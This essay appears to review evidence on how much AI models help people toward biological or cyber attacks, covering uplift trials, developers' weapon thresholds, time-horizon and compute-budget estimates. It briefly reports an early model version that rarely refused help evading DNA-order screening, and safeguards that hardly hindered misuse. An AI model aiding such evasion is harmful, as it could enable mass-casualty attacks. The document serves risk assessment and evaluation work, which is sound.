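"Tacit knowledge" is skill that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. If a lack of it held the novices back, better chatbots would change little. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio, argue that the term lumps together very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They note that thousands of students, including high-school students, learn the basic skills every year.

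The cell culture results support the argument of Jia and colleagues. Sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye are standard examples of tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the control arm succeeded without a teacher. The virus production results support the other side. Fewer than one in five participants in either arm managed it, and 13% reached an intermediate milestone both with and without AI. Even in cloning, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Eight weeks is at the short end of the time that Jia and colleagues allow for learning to carry out a procedure, so their argument is compatible with a low success rate in the trial, but it is much less reassuring about someone who practises for a year.

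Participants may also have used the models badly. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a dish of cells is an obvious thing to ask about. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. By contrast, a trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did much better on written biology questions than novices without it.

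Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users of the models did better in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Heavier users should have done better if poor use was the main problem, but the estimate is too uncertain to exclude a substantial benefit, and some participants may have asked more questions because they were struggling. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped, while those in the AI arm lost confidence in the models, presumably because they had found out about the bad advice.

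Righetti notes in the post for METR that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. Many people are slow to learn how to use AI, and other companies can take months to build helpful tools around a new model. The trial may therefore understate what a model could do for a more practised user, just as a weak scaffold can create an elicitation gap.

Wrong advice is the best-supported explanation for the poor results in cloning, because the notebooks record plans that could not have worked. This explanation will also become outdated fastest as models improve. Bad prompting partly explains the same failures, since a better model could have answered a clumsy question correctly. Nobody has yet published an equally detailed count for virus production, where a lack of practical skill remains a plausible reason for the low success rate.

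Current models still make mistakes when they advise on laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Those decisions are harder than the ones a novice faces when following a standard procedure. The 100 routine tasks in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) may be closer to a novice's work. They test how well agents interpret raw experimental data, including data from failed experiments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in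 places.

### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics think the trial tested the wrong group. They argue that people with training know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so a new model will help them before it helps a beginner. By the time a trial detects uplift among novices, the model may have long been dangerous when used by skilled people. The critics cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had members with graduate degrees working on its biological weapons, and the American anthrax attacks of 2001, in which the prime suspect was a senior government scientist.

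The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would want to kill on a huge scale, the United States would have about 300 such people among its 300 million inhabitants but only 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. A small rise in novices' success rate could then add more risk than a large rise in the PhDs' success rate. This calculation assumes that training doesn't affect whether people want to attack or how likely they are to think of it. Righetti's calculation of yearly risk assumes that it does, and finds that biology PhDs account for most attacks without AI, while science graduates account for most attacks with it.

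Whether to test novices or experienced participants depends on what a developer wants to know. Experienced participants would give an earlier warning, whereas a trial with novices would show whether a danger has spread to millions of people, when it is late to begin work on safeguards. The best participants for the next trial are probably people in between, such as biology graduates with some laboratory experience, who are numerous and can already judge some of the advice they get. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students.

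No published trial appears to have measured uplift among experienced biologists in a laboratory. Righetti expects such studies to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and they differ widely in skill, which adds noise to a small trial. It is also harder to judge whether someone has done something new than whether they have followed an established procedure.

One way around that is a crossover design, in which each biologist does one task with AI and a similar one without it. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between people matter much less. Half would start with AI and half without, in case people do better on the second task because of practice. However, those who start with AI may use what they learned from it in the second task, which would make the trial understate the uplift.

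Such trials are also slow. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether companies' quicker tests of each new model can be trusted. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known biology benchmark cost to build. Adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are there. Experienced staff are scarcer than money, since setting up this first trial took four people more than a year.

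A repeat of the same size would probably detect a large increase in the completion rate but could easily miss a smaller one. If newer models raised the rate by 15 percentage points, from 6.6% to 21.6%, a trial with about 80 people per arm would detect the increase four times out of five. If they only doubled the rate, to 13.2%, Active Site would again need about 320 people per arm.

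## 2025 and 2026: trials on written tasks and the thresholds of developers

Active Site needed a laboratory, $1.9 million and more than a year of preparation to test one generation of AI models. Trials on written or computer-based tasks are much easier to run, and developers have used them to help decide how strong a new model's safeguards should be. Gains have been larger in these trials than in the laboratory trial, but a good written answer is only part of what an attacker would need.

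### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported a trial by the company Scale AI and SecureBio. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can serve both research and harm.) Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six sets over two months. They alternated between using AI models and using only the internet, so the trial largely compares each person's answers with and without models. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program, worked on the two sets of longer tasks. Each typically did one task and was randomly assigned to work with or without models. The available models were much the same as in Active Site's trial.

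Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold gain, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as an odds ratio, and 4.16 appears to be one too, because 17% is only 3.4 times 5%. If accuracy without models was exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 implies 18% accuracy with them, or 3.6 times as many correct answers, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3 times. That is still a large effect, but novices with models got about five out of six answers wrong.

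The gain also varied a lot from one set of tasks to another.

| Tasks | Average score, internet only | Average score, with models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| ABC-Bench, one programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

The scoring helps to explain the high ratios. In the two capabilities tests, each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if the participant selects exactly the true ones. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 60% of the time gets the whole question right 8% of the time. At 75% accuracy per statement, this triples to 24%. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the correct one. The novices with models were closer on every test of this type, so their advantage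 is real, although its size depends on the scoring.

A bigger reservation is that only ten people produced the results for six of the eight sets. Most of them were hourly staff, and some participants in the trial had experience testing language models or writing prompts. Because the ten people gave many answers, the results give a good estimate of how much the models helped them, but a much poorer estimate of how much the models would help novices in general.

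Long-Form Virology was the one set where models didn't help. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the task, so the control group didn't have to search for it, and a model might have helped most with that search. The researchers had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence about whether models help.

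*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, describes Long-Form Virology as the only question set that could fairly be called dual-use. This goes too far, since troubleshooting advice for virology experiments could also help an attacker. The post is more convincing about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But most of the questions were too harmless to trigger a refusal, and participants who didn't mention difficulty may still have had some.

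### Worse than the model alone

Experts had taken four of the sets with only the internet, and novices with models beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts scored 22.2% and the novices 27.7%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had longer limits, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The scores of novices without a model hardly rose as they worked, but experts might have made better use of the extra time.

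Novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. A participant who had copied the stronger answers would have scored far higher.

Participants may have missed those answers because they asked a vague question, used a weaker model, or rejected the right answer when they received it. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Verification is normally a good habit, but a novice may not know enough to tell a mistake from a correct but surprising answer. In this trial, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

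Part of the gap arises because the researchers could pick the best model after marking the answers, whereas participants had to choose one without knowing which was best. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for which Zhang and colleagues report the average score of all models instead of the best model's score, models alone scored 41.1% and novices with models scored 41.3%.

The novices scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, against 21.1% for the best model. However, a few participants had found some of the questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices did better because working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured tasks, but the questions being online is a simpler explanation. This set is therefore a poor basis for claims about what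 people add to a model's performance.

The gap supports Righetti's point that such a trial measures the users' skill as well as the model's. The score of the model working alone shows roughly how much room there is for improvement, at least on tasks that end with a written answer. But deferring to the model is not always reliable. In Active Site's trial, people who trusted the models' advice on cloning often ended up with plans that could not work. Users need to know when to trust the model, and novices with models in Zhang's trial were only partly able to judge this. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for novices without models.

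### Anthropic's own trials

AI companies release each major model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Anthropic's cards report several uplift trials. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. For Claude Opus 4.5, later that year, people with doctorates worked out on paper how to reconstruct a virus. Scores were 1.97 times as high with the model as without it. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with the model earned 64% of the available marks on a catastrophic scenario, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference.

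These trials were small. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier uplift studies typically had 8 to 10 participants. Even a trial with 33 people has few in each arm. Anthropic also designs the trials, chooses the graders and decides what the results mean for its own product.

Graders score plans and also check them for critical errors, because a high-scoring plan can still contain a mistake that would make it fail. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that even the highest-scoring plan from one of its novice trials contained such mistakes. In the Mythos Preview trial a year later, the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

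An average score can therefore hide how much a model changes the chance that a whole plan succeeds. Suppose that a plan has ten essential steps and that the average scores, 0.37 without the model and 0.64 with it, are the chances of getting each step right. If the steps are independent, a plan without errors is about 240 times as likely with the model, but still only about 1% likely. If nobody in either group can get one of the steps right, no plan succeeds, even though the ratio of the average scores is still 1.7.

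### Why the ratios can't be ranked

Anthropic's ratios, in order of publication, are about 2.5, 1.97 and 1.7. The first trial tested novices and the other two tested people with doctorates, who can do more without help and so have less to gain in relative terms. With perfect answers, a group that starts at 0.37 would improve 2.7-fold, and one that starts at 5%, like Zhang's control group, would improve twentyfold. The falling ratios therefore don't show that each new model helped people less than the last.

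The choice of measure can even reverse the order of two trials.

| Measure | Zhang and colleagues (5% → 17%) | Mythos Preview (37% → 64%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of scores | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Difference | 12 points | 27 points |

Zhang's novices gained more by the first two measures, and Anthropic's biologists gained more by the third. Even the third comparison means little, because one trial mostly counted fully correct answers and the other gave marks for parts of a plan. A ratio can show progress between models only if the task, the marking, the kind of participant and the control condition all stay the same. Within Zhang's trial alone, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 5.4, depending on the task.

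### Models, controls and users that keep changing

Keeping those conditions the same is hard. The 16 people whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed about running uplift trials described three difficulties: the models change quickly, the control condition shifts, and participants differ in how well they use AI. All three arose in Zhang's trial. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the data collection, and the researchers made it available to participants. Only 11% of them used it, and it made no significant difference to the results, but if a new model had been popular, the later answers could have stopped being comparable with the earlier ones.

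The control group had to switch to a plain list of web results to avoid the AI summaries that Google now shows with its searches. This kept AI help out of the control group, but an attacker would be unlikely to do the same. If AI summaries alone raised the control group's accuracy from 5% to 10%, the model's ratio would fall from 3.4 to 1.7, even though the people using the model would be just as accurate as before. A trial that allows the ordinary internet would therefore measure what one model adds to the AI already available, which may be what a developer wants to know when deciding on a single release. Estimating how much AI has raised the total risk requires a trial with the plain web, which measures what AI adds altogether.

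Differences in skill at using AI are easier to handle. Researchers can train all participants, test their skill before assigning them to groups, or include a condition in which the model works alone. Anthropic has also tried pairing each biologist with a specialist in using language models. This measures something closer to what a well-organised group could achieve than to what a lone beginner could.

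### Two thresholds for weapons

A trial result matters to a developer if it could change a model's safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger protection, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines both. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier to new weapons of this kind.

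When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, under an earlier version of the policy. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out a dangerous degree of uplift. This was enough to justify the safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous. The 2.5-fold result contributed to the decision, along with tests of the model alone and experts' attempts to misuse it.

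Anthropic has followed the same logic with the CB-1 threshold. For the related automated tests, it set in advance the score at which it would consider a result notable.

| Test | Notable result | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, first task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, second task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
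| Evading DNA-order screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed CB-1 because it is generally more capable than earlier models that the company already treated this way, not because of any of these scores. The company writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. The tests are now much less useful for making that decision. Mythos 5.1 scores more than twice the experts' average on the virology test, so a slightly better or worse model would be classified the same way. When Anthropic updated the way it runs that test, Claude Opus 5 went from slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 to slightly behind it. The company plans to drop the DNA-screening test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would work.

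This also explains why some new models get no uplift trial. Anthropic may skip one for a model that is not at the frontier, since the result is unlikely to change its assessment. Once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may also spend less time determining whether the model has crossed that threshold. This is efficient for the company, but it leaves outsiders who want to estimate yearly risk with fewer measurements just when the models are becoming more useful to an attacker.

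### Judging whether a model can replace a specialist

For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on human judgement. It asked experts in biological and chemical defence to work through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate the uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). None of them gave the model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

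The company also commissioned an exercise on a harmless counterpart of the problem, protecting a crop from an imagined engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them experts in plant disease, were each paired with a specialist in language models and had 16 hours to produce a research plan. The two teams with a plant disease expert scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from those teams. The best team without an expert outscored one of the teams with an expert on every measure.

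Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show whether a generalist with the model matches a specialist without it, which is the comparison the CB-2 definition calls for. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but a control group would have provided better evidence.

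Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. It cited a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration, and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. These are sensible reasons to doubt that a model could replace an expert, but the card gives no rule for how many such mistakes are too many.

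Despite the verdict, Anthropic restricted access to the model's more sensitive biological abilities, as it had done for Mythos 5.

### The new definition of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, among the changes to the company's policy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old trigger was a model that could "significantly help" with such weapons, and the new one is a model that can "functionally substitute" for experts.

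The two definitions require different evidence. A trial that compares people with and without a model can show whether the model helps significantly, once someone has decided how much help is significant. The trial can't show whether the model replaces a leading specialist unless it also includes leading specialists, who are few and hard to recruit. The new definition is more specific but harder to test, and probably harder to meet.

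Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the change narrows the threshold to a single path to harm. A model could, for instance, make a new weapon more likely by greatly speeding up a team that already has a specialist. The timing of the change adds weight to this objection. Two months earlier, in June, when the threshold still depended on the phrase "significantly help", Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and said that the version without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. "Significantly uplift" is hard to distinguish from "significantly help", although the statement doesn't specify whether it concerns new weapons or known ones.

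A threshold also protects people only if the safeguards behind it are running, which capability tests don't show. The same article in The Next Web notes the report's disclosure that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

### The system cards of November 2026

By the autumn, Anthropic was judging new models largely by comparison with the previous one. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the earlier model's disqualifying weaknesses. This method works for a single step, but after ten modest steps the latest model could be far more capable than the one experts first examined, even if no single comparison had raised concern.

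The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, describes another planning exercise for teams with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the estimates imply that they worked about seven times as fast with the model, compared with about four times for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders found subtle errors of judgement throughout. The increase in speed therefore does not imply an equal increase in danger, though it gives teams more time to improve their plans.

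Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, without saying what score would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it matters. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, from earlier in the year, also approved of a release while warning that the process behind it was breaking down.

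Anthropic's cards give a partial answer, which is to add safeguards while the company is still unsure. It offers the new model to the general public only as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos 5.2. This caution reduces the harm from a mistaken verdict, but it doesn't show when the present safeguards will stop being enough.

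A fixed score also has drawbacks as a threshold. The experts' average on the virology test was once a reasonable warning level, but models now exceed it by so much that it no longer distinguishes between them. A better trigger would be the result of a comparison, such as graders being unable to tell the work of generalists using the model from that of leading specialists working without it. Anthropic could announce the number of teams and the margin in advance, and still overrule the result if it explained why.

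OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes separate biology evaluations for each. OpenAI rated both of its new models High for biological and chemical abilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These levels are broad. OpenAI had also rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model it built for biological research, High rather than Critical, although it was better at biology than the general model it came from.

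Some newer evaluations test the model without a human user. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and another in which it carries out simulated laboratory work. Such tests avoid the problem of unskilled users and are easy to repeat on the next model. They measure the model's progress towards doing research independently. Converting their scores into the chance that a person completes a dangerous task would require the kind of expert judgement that SaferAI used for cyberattacks.

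The clearest case of a test changing a release came from an outside evaluator, SecureBio. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability, but it found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. Versions with all the safeguards on refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. The result was easy to act on because everyone agreed that the model should refuse and a developer can correct a missing refusal quickly, whereas there is no similar agreement about how much uplift is too much.

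### Cyberattacks

Developers rely less on trials with people when they assess the risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic's summary of its cyber tests of Opus 5.5 compares the model's scores with those of earlier Anthropic models, but does not compare how people perform with and without the model. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels, and left them at High for biology.

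The difference in method is reasonable because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, whereas a biological attack still requires a person to do physical work. If the agent can finish the task alone, its own success rate is a better guide to the danger than the average result of people who may hold it back, as Zhang's novices often did. A controlled trial could still show whether someone with no hacking experience can choose a target, set the agent up and notice when it has gone wrong, which tests of the agent can't. As agents take over more of this work, the risk will depend less on the user's skill and more on how long a task the agent can complete and how much computing power the user can afford.

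## 2025 and 2026: success rates by task length and computing budget

Evaluators sometimes need to estimate a model's success rate on a task they have never run, perhaps because running it would be too dangerous or too expensive. They can base the estimate partly on how long the task would take a skilled person, since AI agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR used this pattern to define a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

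Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measures how long its tasks take humans. About four software engineers usually attempt each of the 228 tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few usable attempts and used an expert's estimate instead.

### From human hours to a probability

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

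p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours, β is 0.8, and a specialist estimates that an untested hacking task would take a skilled person 40 hours. Then t/h is 5, 5^0.8 is about 3.6, and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 3.6), or about 22%. The same curve gives 84% for a one-hour task. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is about 1 hour 25 minutes.

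METR's latest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. A tenfold increase in that length would raise the predicted success rate on the 40-hour task from 22% to 64%.

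The trend is better established than any single model's horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With β again at 0.8, that interval implies a success rate between 17% and 60% on a 40-hour task. METR had few tasks long enough to narrow this interval. After it revised its tasks in January 2026, 31 would take a person at least 8 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

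ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster of AI progress can tolerate that error because it affects every model, but it would directly bias an estimate of the chance that one model completes one task.

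The choice of curve matters even more for long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute of human time, so that p = 0.5^(t/h). Here are the two curves for a model with an 8-hour horizon:

| Human time for the task | Logistic curve, β = 0.8 | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 92% |
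| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 3% |
| 160 hours | 8% | 1 in a million |

Ord has since dropped the constant-risk idea because success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than it predicts. But small probabilities read off either curve are unreliable. In the table, the curves differ by only eight percentage points for an hour's work and by a factor of about 90,000 for a month's.

### One task is not the average

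A prediction of 22% is an average over tasks of the same length. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a logistic curve with β of 1 or less can arise even if every task has a constant risk of failure, as long as that risk differs between tasks.

For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 32 hours on the other half. Its average success rates on tasks of 1, 8 and 40 hours are then 84%, 45% and 21%, close to the logistic column above. But no 40-hour task has a success rate near 21%, because the agent completes the easier kind 42% of the time and the harder kind about once in a million attempts. An evaluator who knows only that a dangerous task takes 40 hours can't tell which kind it is.

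Real results are similarly lopsided. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. They also found that, for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken is a very weak predictor of difficulty. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

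Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Horizons can differ even between two sets of technical tasks. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes on METR's tasks and 24 minutes in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a different benchmark.

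In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting several hours, but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running a trained model).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal figures with horizons based on benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the benchmark-based horizons are extrapolated from a general index of ability. But according to Faisal, OpenAI concedes that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

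Whether that gap is reassuring depends on the dangerous task. When breaking into a computer network, as in a benchmark task, an agent can usually tell at once whether a step has worked. Planning a biological attack gives no such feedback, so a time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to how well an agent would do it.

When evaluators can run the task, the curve is best used as a prior, because a few direct tests should outweigh a prediction from task length. If an evaluator gives the 22% prediction the weight of a single run and then sees ten failures, the estimate falls to 0.22/11, or 2%. Ten successes would instead raise it to 93%.

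### The same agent with more tokens

A horizon also depends on how long the evaluator lets the agent work. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran leading models on tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and health care, and tracked how scores changed as the computing budget went from low to very high.

An evaluator can use one set of runs to estimate success rates at several budgets. They run the agent with a large budget, record how many tokens it had used when it succeeded, and count the successes that came before each smaller limit. This works if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit, which may not be true if it is told its budget and adjusts its work to fit.

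On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, success rates rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. The newest models scored even higher with over 100 million. On software engineering benchmarks, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak.

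A fixed token budget distorts estimates most for long tasks. AISI compared the human time for 289 cyber and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one, and found that longer tasks needed more tokens. The models AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, an evaluator could have seen 1,000 failures in 1,000 runs and reported an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate. That figure would have been correct only for an agent stopped at a twelfth of the tokens the task required.

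For one recent model, the 80% horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For current frontier models, the same increase raises it from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14.

A larger budget helps newer models more, so progress appears faster when the budget is larger. Among models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, a trend 60% steeper would double them about every three months. Over a year, horizons would grow about fivefold at the smaller budget and fourteenfold at the larger one.

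These are also averages, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A developer can't assume that a new model with a longer horizon is better at a particular dangerous task, or that an older one is safe because its horizon is shorter.

### One long run or many short ones

Someone with 50 million tokens can use them on a single run or divide them among several. A long run gives the agent more time to explore and fix its mistakes, while separate runs let it start over after a bad early decision.

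To compare the options, an evaluator needs the chance of at least one success in k tries. If an agent has succeeded in c of n runs at a task, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 20 runs and five tries, there are 15,504 possible groups of five, of which 6,188 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or 60%.

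Putting the measured rate of 15% into the formula for independent runs gives 1 − 0.85^5, or 56%. That shortcut is too low on average, whereas the counting formula is right on average whenever k is no larger than n and the runs at the task are independent. (Zhao uses its mirror image to estimate the chance that several runs all succeed.)

In this invented example, an evaluator runs an agent 20 times at one task, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and counts the successes at three limits:

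| Limit per run | Successes in 20 runs | Runs that 50 million tokens buy | Estimated chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 10 million tokens | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 50 million tokens | 9 | 1 | 45% |

Five medium runs are more likely to produce at least one success here than one long run, even though the long run has three times the success rate of a medium one. If the task had needed at least 30 million tokens, as "The Last Ones" does, only the long run could have worked. Neither approach is always better, so an evaluator who tests only one may miss the attacker's better option. The comparison assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which is easy when the output is a password but not when it is a written plan with a hidden mistake.

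The 0% in the top row is unreliable because 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 13.9% per run. At that rate, 20 more tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. But when k equals n, a single success makes the estimate 100%. Evaluators therefore need many more runs than the number of tries they want to predict.

Pooling different tasks before applying the formula is also a mistake. Suppose an agent succeeds in all ten runs of one task and none of the ten runs of another. The estimated chances of at least one success in five tries are 100% for the first task and 0% for the second, an average of 50%. Pooling the runs gives 10 successes in 20 and an estimate of 98%. On most of METR's tasks, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, so this error could be large in practice. The formula also assumes that every try starts from scratch, so an attacker who saves progress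 between tries may do better than the estimate.

### What an attacker could pay

A success rate used in a risk estimate should therefore be reported with its computing budget, preferably as a curve of success against tokens. AISI now evaluates models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more computing still lets a model complete harder tasks. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score at that budget is only a lower bound.

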